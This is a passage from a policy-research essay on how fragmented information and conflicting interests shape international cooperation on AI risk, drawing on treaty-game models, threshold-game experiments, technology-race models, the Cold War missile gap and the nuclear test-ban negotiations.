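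The countries in these two models act separately, whereas a treaty also depends on which countries join. In *Subjective Beliefs in International Agreements*, İriş, Im and Ko (2020) found that pessimism can increase the number of countries that sign while reducing the effort they make, and that optimism does the reverse. They studied agreements on global public goods in general, so optimism may not mean what it does for Masoudi and colleagues, whose optimist believes pollution will do little damage.

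A simplified treaty game, not taken from their work, shows how expecting less benefit could enlarge a treaty. Suppose a unit of effort costs a country 9.5 and benefits every country by 2. Five is the smallest membership that makes acting together worthwhile, because each member then gains 5 × 2 = 10. If one of the five leaves, the other four stop, so each has a reason to stay. A sixth member would do better to leave and benefit from the others' effort. If all the countries instead believe the benefit is only 1, the smallest worthwhile treaty has ten members, and each of the ten knows the treaty would collapse without it.

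İriş and colleagues also report that, in their model, a stable coalition can include countries with different kinds of belief, so countries do not have to share an outlook before signing the same treaty. When all the members of a stable coalition hold the same kind of belief, it is the more optimistic one.

### A panel that chooses what to reveal

If estimates matter, an expert panel that speaks to every government might bring their estimates closer together. *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022) models a panel like the UN's climate body, which may or may not have learned how harmful emissions are. The panel can report what it knows or say nothing, but it cannot lie, because outsiders could check its claims and lying would damage its reputation.

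The panel wants countries to cut emissions by the amount that is best for the world. Even when countries know the truth, they cut less than that, because each ignores some or all of the harm it does to others. The panel therefore gladly reports bad news but would prefer to withhold good news. Countries understand this and suspect that silence means good news. If they know that the panel always learns the truth, they can be sure of it, and the panel might as well report everything.

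If the panel learns the truth only with probability θ, silence may be innocent. Measure the harm from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the outset. The panel then stays silent whenever the harm is below

$$h = 1-\frac{1}{\theta}+\frac{\sqrt{1-\theta}}{\theta}$$

At θ = 0.75, h is one third. Countries that hear nothing lower their estimate from one half to that same value. As the panel becomes better informed, h approaches 0 and the panel can hide less and less.

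Even full disclosure may not bring more countries into a treaty. A higher shared estimate of the danger makes every country cut more, and it can also discourage members from leaving. But under the quadratic costs that economists conventionally assume, it doesn't discourage them, and the number of countries that join does not depend on the estimate.

Unlike governments in a fragmented information environment, the countries in this model also begin with the same belief, interpret the panel's silence in the same way, and accept that it cannot get away with a lie. Some governments do not accept that about real panels. President Trump, for example, accused climate scientists of having a political agenda after the UN panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. If one government thinks the experts exaggerate, a report that raises every other government's estimate of the danger may leave that government's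 unchanged and widen the gap.

### Not knowing who will lose

Ignorance can sometimes help states to agree. Suppose a disaster will cost one of three countries $12 billion, and together they can prevent it by paying $3 billion each. While nobody knows which country is at risk, each has an expected loss of $4 billion, so all three gain by paying. Once scientists identify the victim, the other two have no selfish reason to pay. This is the veil-of-uncertainty argument, which holds that states more readily accept a rule that benefits them as a group when they cannot tell whether they will individually win or lose from it.

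An influential paper by Na and Shin (1998) found such an effect in a model of three countries negotiating an environmental treaty. Vosooghi and Caparrós report that the early literature generally agreed that learning reduces effort, but that more general models by Kolstad (2007) and by Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) showed that it does not always do so. The example above suggests one reason. The victim could offer each of the others 3 to take part, pay 9 in all including its own share, and still save itself 3. Where such payments are possible, countries can still reach a deal when they know who will lose.

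Shared ignorance also differs from fragmentation, in which states may each be confident of different things. Whether they contribute then depends on which way they are mistaken. If each of the three countries is convinced that one of the others will be the victim, none will contribute, but if each fears that it will be the victim itself, all will, although at least two of them are wrong.

Loss of control over AI fits the argument only partly, since Roussel and colleagues treat it as a disaster for everyone. The question of who will win the race fits better. In the earlier example, the leader had a 73% chance of winning, both states had a C of 1, and the follower refused to pause. If neither state knew which was ahead, then once its C reached about 0.5, each would prefer to pause if the other did, and a mutual pause would become possible again. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about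 relative capabilities to have this effect, though they did not model it. Mistaken certainty could be worse than ignorance, because two equal states would both race if each believed it was as far behind as the follower in the example.

### Experiments with a danger threshold

Economists have tested some of these ideas on people playing for real money. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each player could buy poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten cost 10 cents each, and another ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a danger threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying chips, players announced a target for the group and a pledge for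 themselves, neither of them binding.

The threshold was 150 chips on average in every version of the game, but in most versions the players knew only a range. The theory predicts a sharp change in behaviour at a certain width of this range. Suppose the range is R chips wide and the other players are doing their share. One more expensive chip costs €1, returns 5 cents, and reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. It is worth buying if 15/R is at least 0.95, that is, if R is at most 15.8.

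| Range of the threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 game, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the 140-to-160 game, where the range was ten chips wider, every group suffered it, much as the theory predicts. Promises also lost their value as the range widened, and players admitted afterwards that in the wider games they had made them mainly to get others to contribute.

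In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups cooperated about as well without knowing how bad the disaster would be, provided they knew where the threshold was. If this carries over to AI, states could tolerate a lot of doubt about how destructive a system would be, but not about which level of capability makes it dangerous. The second question is probably harder for AI researchers to answer.

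Real states negotiate repeatedly and learn as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) imitated this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, in which 240 people played a ten-round game in 40 groups of six. Each player began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

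Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that stayed uncertain throughout. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 did not help, and groups that received it had a 38% chance. A warning that narrowed it to $108–$132 led groups to contribute significantly more and raised their chance to 61%, but with ten groups in each condition, the higher chance could be due to luck. Uncertainty did less damage than in the Magdeburg game. Repeated play may explain this, but the two games also differed in other ways.

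Precise knowledge did not make people cautious. After the narrow warning, $22 from each player would have guaranteed safety, but players gave just under $21 on average. Only 20% of the groups reached the safe total. The rest accepted a real chance of losing almost everything to save a dollar or two each.

A larger follow-up, Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, had 750 people play online in groups of five and varied how much money they had to contribute to be safe. When the threshold was certain and required half of the players' money, every group reached it. When it was just as certain but required three quarters, only 64% did. When the higher threshold was uncertain, 28% of groups reached its average level. Players in the two certain games had equally good information, so the drop from 100% to 64% came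 from the higher cost alone. The further drop to 28% came from uncertainty. The experiment therefore offers some support to both sides of the debate over information and interests.

In all of these threshold games, the experimenters gave everyone in a group the same information, and the players knew that they shared the same uncertainty. The results therefore show how shared uncertainty affects cooperation. Giving half the group one account of the danger and half another may have a different effect.

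The incentives in the Magdeburg game do suggest what might happen if players' estimates differed. Suppose that five players believe the threshold lies between 149 and 151 chips and five believe it lies between 145 and 155. The second range is five times as wide as the first, but both are narrower than 15.8 chips, so everyone has a reason to contribute if the others do. Now suppose that the ranges are 14 and 17 chips wide. The two groups nearly agree, but because 17 exceeds 15.8, the players with the wider range gain by holding back, and the ten players probably can't reach the threshold without their expensive chips. As in the race model, whether both groups' estimates fall on the same side of the critical value matters more than how much they differ.

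Disagreement about where the danger begins is a different problem. If half the players are sure that the threshold lies between 95 and 105 chips and the other half are sure that it lies between 145 and 155, all of them are certain enough to act, but the first half will see no reason to go beyond 105. The size of the gap matters a great deal because the group needs a single number. Two governments could face the same difficulty over a cap on the computing power that companies use to train AI, if both feared losing control but one placed the danger line ten times higher than the other. They could adopt the lower cap, but the less worried government would then give up systems it considers safe, and would probably want something in return.

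## How does divided information affect trust between rivals and approval at home?

Two governments could agree on how dangerous AI is and still fail to act together. Each might expect the other to cheat, or one might be unable to win approval for an agreement at home. In the two-state race model, a state whose cost of lost control was 1 would pause only if it thought its rival was at least 70% likely to pause. If it put the chance at 60%, it would race, even if the rival intended to pause.

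### Secrets and bluffs

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight, when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing beforehand on how to divide what is in dispute. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* recounts his two main reasons. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, and a strong one may hide a new weapon so that rivals don't prepare a defence. Rivals therefore discount each other's statements, even the true ones. Second, a state often cannot commit itself to keeping a bargain once its position improves.

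Fearon's argument implies that a less fragmented information environment would have limited benefits. If Americans and Chinese all read the same newspapers, their governments would still keep secrets and have reasons to bluff. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also considers the commitment problem more serious than private information for superintelligence. Even if a state on the verge of a decisive lead revealed everything about its systems, its promise to use them kindly would be no more believable.

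### When knowing more about a rival makes a race safer

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state has a fixed research capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance of winning follows the formula from the earlier race model, with the lead in performance as the gap and the decisiveness of the race, *m*, in place of 1/σ. A state that leads by 0.5 in performance wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 95% of the time when *m* is 6.

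The winner then deploys the technology, which goes well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The quantity η, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins.

They compared three conditions:

- With no information, neither state knows even its own capability. Each is so unsure whether cutting corners would help that it takes relatively little risk.
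- With private information, each state knows only its own capability. Strong states can afford to be careful, so the danger comes mainly from weak states that cut corners and win.
- With public information, both states know both capabilities. If they are far apart, they compete less. If they are close, both sacrifice safety to get ahead.

The no-information condition is always at least as safe as the private one. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is so decisive that small leads settle it. In the paper's main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge stops being safer when decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6. Greater decisiveness also generally makes the race more dangerous, whatever the states know.

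The reason for the switch is clearest in an extremely decisive race, where the state with the higher performance always wins. If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to 1, where η is the level of enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance.

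In this model, a state may not know its rival's capability, but it knows the correct range of possibilities. Fragmentation could create a worse problem than uncertainty by making states confident in false beliefs. If one state were 0.45 ahead but both believed they were level, then by the same formula both would abandon safety entirely, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 100%.

Beliefs about a rival's aims also matter because they affect enmity. If the leader that is 0.45 ahead expected to lose 0.5 instead of 0.9 from a rival's victory, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 instead of 0.5. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses a related model, likewise finds that a lagging state will gamble on an unsafe technology when the two sides are highly adversarial and the gap is small. With moderate hostility, it holds back unless it catches up. News that persuades each country that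 the other intends to dominate it could therefore make both less careful, even if their views on the technology's dangers did not change.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States badly misjudged a rival's capability. The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, soon afterwards. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter (1975) report in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, that the agency's analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. The table compares the official American estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

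| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The main estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts could see the Soviet Union testing missiles and assumed it would deploy the model it was testing. Soviet leaders had instead decided to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one. By April 1960 an American working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range. But U-2 spy planes had not covered large parts of the country, so officials could still suppose the missing launchers were there.

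Information was also fragmented inside the American government. The Air Force kept a list of suspected sites that it shared with the other agencies only after a formal demand. When the agencies forecast Soviet strength for mid-1963, the Air Force predicted 700 launchers, the CIA's director favoured 400, and the Army and Navy predicted 200. Their joint estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which, according to Parkinson and Potter, served the short-term interests of the individual services.

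Better evidence arrived within a year. Satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in May 1961 the CIA circulated a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, that the missile gap was a hoax. An intelligence estimate that September, published by the U.S. State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put current Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, which included the actual figure of 91. The Air Force still dissented and expected about 250.

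Emery-Xu and colleagues use this episode to illustrate the danger of private information when the real gap is large. In their account, Khrushchev hoped that Americans who believed they were far behind would give up the race, but his bluff led them to build faster. The researchers suggest that credible disclosure of Soviet weakness might have prevented the build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth in 1961, which casts some doubt on this. It had 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's 4 at that point, and it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of future Soviet growth, plans already under way and the armed services' interests could all have kept the programme going. The case also fits the model imperfectly, since much of the build-up consisted of making more of a weapon that already worked.

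The space race fits the opposite prediction better. Sputnik publicly showed that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.

### Getting an agreement accepted at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments but also need the support of people at home who can block the result. A win-set is the range of agreements those people would accept. A successful agreement must lie within every party's win-set, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap.

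Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, to cover informal and undemocratic approval as well as the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. In China today, party bodies, the armed forces and perhaps large AI companies could have a similar influence.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit their largest AI data centres. The Senate would accept no fewer than 6 visits, because it fears Chinese cheating. The Chinese leadership could persuade its security services to accept no more than 10, because they fear spying. Any number from 6 to 10 would be acceptable to both sides. Now suppose American media report mostly on Chinese deception, and Chinese media mostly on American espionage. If this coverage raises the Senate's minimum to 9 and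 lowers the security services' maximum to 7, no agreement is possible, even though neither team of negotiators has changed its view of AI or of the other side.

In this example, the hostile coverage shrinks the win-sets. Separation between the two media systems makes this worse, because an explanation that might reassure American senators may never reach them from Chinese sources they trust. But separation can also help by letting each government describe the same deal in the way that suits its own audience. Washington and Beijing have already given different accounts of their understanding on military AI, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. This flexibility is limited because the two sides must ultimately ratify an identical agreement, as Putnam notes, and a rule on inspections would need to include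 a number.

Small win-sets also damage trust. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get its promise approved at home. Fear of either can prevent a deal. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties, since one who can say "I could never get it accepted at home" may get a better deal. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A foreign government that misunderstands American politics will struggle to tell such a warning from a bluff.

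It is less certain how much any of this depends on the general public. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the United States, Germany and Japan each adopted policies that a powerful minority within its own government already wanted. Ministries, parties and business groups made most of the decisions, and foreign pressure helped these minorities win. But Putnam observes that arms-for-hostages talks between the American and Iranian governments collapsed as soon as they became public, even though both governments seem to have favoured a deal.

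*The Ratification Premium* combines a formal theory with historical cases, and belongs to a line of research showing that even democratic leaders can bypass voters by making deals with other elites. A president seeking an AI treaty might, for instance, win over doubtful senators by promising more money for defence. If so, what a few dozen senators hear about China matters more than what the average American hears. However, the historical cases do not measure how much influence either group has, and senators eventually face voters.

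### What each side thinks the other wants

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 36% thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were not sure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reported a poll with similar results abroad, where clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries placed China first. It also noted that the best American and Chinese models were only a few percentage points apart on hard tests. President Trump, by contrast, has called the United States the world leader in the field, and the public's view is probably the less accurate of the two.

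Those who think they are behind tend to find a pause less attractive, as the follower did in the race model. In the same Pew survey, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. This partisan gap matches what the parties' leaders emphasize, but it does not show who influenced whom.

Chinese polling covers American intentions more generally. In the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an online survey with 2,000 valid responses, 79% agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, and 15% agreed that it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. About 60% rated strategic competition with the United States as a high or very high threat to China, twice the share who gave uncontrolled advanced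 AI that rating. A Chinese leader might therefore find it easier to explain a concession as a way to calm relations with Washington than as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The centre also tested how the tone of news affects opinion. Some respondents read positive, neutral or negative reports about trade between the two countries before they rated the United States out of 100, while a control group read nothing. Average ratings were 48 after positive reports, 50 after neutral ones and 35 after negative ones, compared with 41 in the control group. This suggests that news coverage can shift opinion, at least for a few minutes, and that even neutral coverage is more favourable than what respondents already had in mind. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts or extends to support for an agreement.

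Other surveys show similar distrust but also some room for diplomacy. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) found in 2025 that only 17% of Chinese respondents considered the United States a friend, but a majority wanted a mix of cooperation and containment. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) also found negative opinions of the United States in a survey of 2,506 people run by the Carter Center and Emory University. Most respondents saw the country as a threat, though the Carter Center reports that they still saw potential for cooperation.

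### Is the race real?

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the two countries are competing but considers the prevailing view in Washington incomplete. In that view, the United States and China are in a decisive race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and the winner will gain a permanent advantage.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) goes further and calls the story misleading, because Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds that Chinese developers talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions. American spending looks more like a sprint, with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announcing $650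 billion for AI in 2026.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees, arguing that the Chinese party-state now regards general intelligence as both attainable and necessary, and is pursuing it while also spreading AI through the economy. The two accounts partly describe different things, since a government can care most about using AI in factories and hospitals while its leading companies aim for AGI. Together, they support the claim that China is competing hard. They give much weaker support to the claim that it would refuse any limit in order to reach AGI first, which is the claim that would justify racing regardless.

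Lobbying has given the race story some of its influence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the technology industry has used the story to argue for military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is right, the information reaching a small policy elite may be distorted even where the public has many sources.

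Chinese suspicion of the United States has a firmer basis. According to reports cited by The Wire China, the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly to secure an American lead in AGI. In September 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called advanced chips the "crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the talks with Beijing. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington wants to keep China behind in AI without being misled by a closed media system, and better information would confirm that belief. This supports the view that conflicting interests matter more than fragmentation.

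Leaders also talk about AI differently in public. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasts Trump's talk of a strategic race with Xi's emphasis on keeping the technology under human control. Following Fearon, each government has reason to suspect that the other's statements are strategic. Americans may read Xi's call for control as an attempt to slow down the country in the lead, and it could be both that and a sincere concern.

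### Do governments need the media to understand each other?

One reason to doubt that fragmentation matters is that governments learn about rivals from intelligence services and direct talks, not from newspapers. Satellites and a spy, for example, corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap while American and Soviet media were still divided. Some evidence about AI is even easier to obtain. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, American specialists could test its abilities directly. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) argued that such releases had strengthened the perception that China was no longer merely catching up.

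Direct talks have also begun. But Greer said most governments have no dedicated AI department, so it is unclear whom to contact when something goes wrong, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*.

But US intelligence agencies took about four years to correct the false belief in a missile gap, and for part of that time they made the error worse. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) blamed the scare on the impression that Soviet missile and space successes had made on intelligence analysts, policymakers, legislators and the public. Analysts had secret sources, but the mood around them still influenced their judgment. An AI model kept inside a company's data centre is also harder to observe than a launch site, and a government's intentions are harder still.

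Intelligence is also of limited use at home, because the people who must approve an agreement often cannot see the evidence or do not believe it. In January 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told senators in a closed hearing that the Soviet Union was not running a crash missile programme. The figures he defended were already far too high, but the senators were sceptical, and several influential ones backed the Air Force officers who thought the danger was greater. Dulles also would not explain how the agency knew about failed Soviet tests, because that would have exposed its sources. A president with good evidence that China was keeping an AI agreement could face the same problem.

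## How did nuclear rivals reach agreements despite separate information?

The Cold War talks between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear tests are especially useful evidence about fragmentation, because for five years they centred on a factual question, whether anyone could tell a secret underground explosion from an earthquake.

### The Geneva experts

Fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere made a test ban popular in the 1950s. The Soviet government wanted to stop testing first and set up monitoring later, but the American government wanted monitoring first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. They agreed to send scientists to Geneva, where the Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet government saw the meeting as a formality on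 the way to a treaty, while the American government saw it as a study of whether a treaty was feasible.

Underground tests were the hardest to identify because they had to be distinguished from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so when its fastest waves (P-waves) reach a distant station, the ground there should first move up. An earthquake first moves the ground up at some stations and down at others, so a clear downward first movement at even one station identifies an earthquake. Upward first movements at a few stations don't rule out an earthquake, because the ground might have moved down somewhere else. The experts had records of only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which yielded 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

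American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations around the world. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 stations. The British delegation suggested 160 to 170, which could identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more. Everyone accepted the British proposal. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain unexplained, and the experts did not settle who would decide whether inspectors could visit the sites.

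*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, describes how evidence sometimes changed the Soviet position at a conference of experts. When the Soviets overestimated how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations from real tests, and the Soviets accepted the shorter ranges. After weeks of delay, they also agreed that aircraft carrying foreign observers could collect radioactive debris over Soviet territory. Scoville attributed these concessions partly to Moscow's desire for an agreement. The experts agreed on a report, but people on the same side disagreed about what that agreement meant. The American physicist Edward Teller and other critics considered the conference a Soviet propaganda victory.

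### Same data, different conclusions

In October 1958 the United States conducted the Hardtack II test series. Two of the underground explosions produced useful seismic records, and these were discouraging. The strongest signals were only about 60% as large as seismologists had expected from the Rainier data. American seismologists also decided that to trust the direction of a first movement, they needed it to be three times as large as the background noise, instead of twice.

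Together, these changes meant that a reliable reading needed a signal 2.5 times (1.5/0.6) as strong as the Geneva experts had planned for. The Americans apparently used a formula in which yield rises with the 1.5th power of signal strength, so the explosion would have to be about four times as large (2.5<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 4). This fits the official conclusion that the experts' statements about 5-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones.

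Inspections also became a bigger problem. If an explosion of a given size makes a weaker signal, it resembles smaller earthquakes, which are more common. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

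Officials in Washington knew the new data would look like a trick. At a meeting on 30 December 1958, described in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, they decided to brief the Soviet delegation before announcing the data publicly, even though some journalists already knew about it. The chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, thought the Soviets would be suspicious at first but would then probably accept the data as accurate. Instead, the Soviets refused for months to consider it, because the seismographs were not the type specified in Geneva.

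A theory from Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation made matters worse. If a country set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it.

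Experts from both sides finally examined the data together in late 1959. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that they disagreed along national lines about the instruments, the theories and the interpretation of the data. For example, they disputed readings from a shadow zone, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from an explosion, where the Earth's structure spreads out and weakens seismic waves. The Americans included these readings in their averages, which made the explosions look smaller and harder to detect and so strengthened the case for inspections. The Soviets wanted to leave them out. Each delegation preferred the method that suited its government. The group could not agree on a joint conclusion and attached separate Soviet, British and American statements to its report.

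Sharing data was not enough to produce a shared assessment. The evidence was thin enough to allow both interpretations, but experts from the same countries had agreed in 1958 with even less evidence. By late 1959 the numbers had clearer political consequences, because a higher count of suspicious events meant more foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Those consequences probably explain more of the split than the quality of the data does.

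### The treaty of 1963

The negotiators then bargained over how many inspections to allow. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered three. American research then moved closer to the more optimistic Soviet view. For example, better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40. President Kennedy lowered the American demand to 8 to 10 inspections, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Better evidence had helped narrow the gap from 17 inspections to between five and eight, but neither leader would close it. Even if they had agreed on a number, the US Senate would probably have rejected a comprehensive ban.

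The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a test ban by excluding underground tests. In April 1959 President Eisenhower had suggested a ban limited to the atmosphere and oceans, but Khrushchev rejected it. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft that also covered space, and the Soviets rejected that too. In July 1963 Khrushchev changed his mind, and negotiators in Moscow completed a text almost identical to the 1962 draft within ten days. The negotiators never resolved the seismological dispute. American officials tried to arrange meetings between Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, and his Soviet counterparts, but heard that all of them were away or unavailable.

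The science of detecting atmospheric tests had not changed much in those eleven months. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to nuclear war and, in Richards and Zavales's account, convinced both of the need to improve relations. This supports the view that interests matter more than information. Shared evidence played a background role, because radioactivity had risen around the world after the large test series of 1961 and 1962, and scientists were warning about contaminated milk. Soviet citizens, however, could not pressure their government as Western voters could, so the treaty did not depend on a shared public debate between the two countries.

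The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not provide for inspections. Each side relied on national technical means, surveillance that a state can carry out without the other's cooperation. This worked because atmospheric explosions release debris and sound waves that cross borders. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. American military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued, and over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

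### What better seismology could and could not do

The Americans had been too pessimistic about the monitoring system proposed in 1958. Richards and Zavales conclude that it would have worked down to about magnitude 3. The United States had wanted magnitude 4, so the system would have been about ten times as sensitive as necessary. Seismologists also found a far more reliable way to identify explosions than checking whether the ground first moved up or down, but it came too late for the negotiations. They compared short-period waves with surface waves, which spread across the ground. A 1963 study found that most earthquakes produced surface waves at least five times as large as the largest from explosions with similar short-period waves.

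Doubts about monitoring helped prevent a comprehensive nuclear test ban, even though the American, Soviet and British leaders all apparently wanted one. This is the strongest evidence here that poor information can prevent states from reaching an agreement. But by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted, and governments did not agree on a comprehensive treaty until 1996. Scientific uncertainty cannot explain those last three decades of delay. A better explanation is that governments wanted to keep developing weapons.

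Better measurements could also correct a false accusation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but during the 1980s it remained stuck in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Seismologists estimated a test's yield in kilotons, *Y*, from its magnitude, *m*:

$$m = a + b\log_{10}Y$$

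The values of *a* and *b* depend on the local rock. Richards and Zavales give 3.92 and 0.81 for the Nevada test site, and 4.45 and 0.75 for part of the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. With the Soviet values, a test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Applying the Nevada values to that magnitude would give an estimated yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American scientists had known since the early 1960s that the rock made a difference, but measuring the difference properly required instruments closer to the Soviet site.

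In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. By July, American seismologists were recording near Semipalatinsk. In 1988 the governments conducted joint experiments in which each measured an explosion at the other's site. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in 1990. Shared data helped once both governments were willing to collect it. The scientists showed that such cooperation could work, but they needed permission from Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which had its own reasons to want limits on testing.

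The comprehensive treaty of 1996 made such sharing routine. Its global network includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as the Geneva experts had recommended, as well as instruments that detect sound in the air and oceans and sample radioactive particles. The treaty also allows inspections, but only after it enters into force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States and China.

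### Satellites and the agreements of 1972

Satellite photographs allowed each government to count the other's missile launchers without asking for access. The photographs had already helped end the missile gap scare, and they made two agreements possible in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile defense sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

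Both agreements relied on national technical means, which are each country's own surveillance systems. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's surveillance or impede it by deliberately concealing weapons. This made the surveillance common knowledge, since each government knew that the other was watching and that the other knew it was being watched. Neither government had to trust the other's statements or publish its own photographs.

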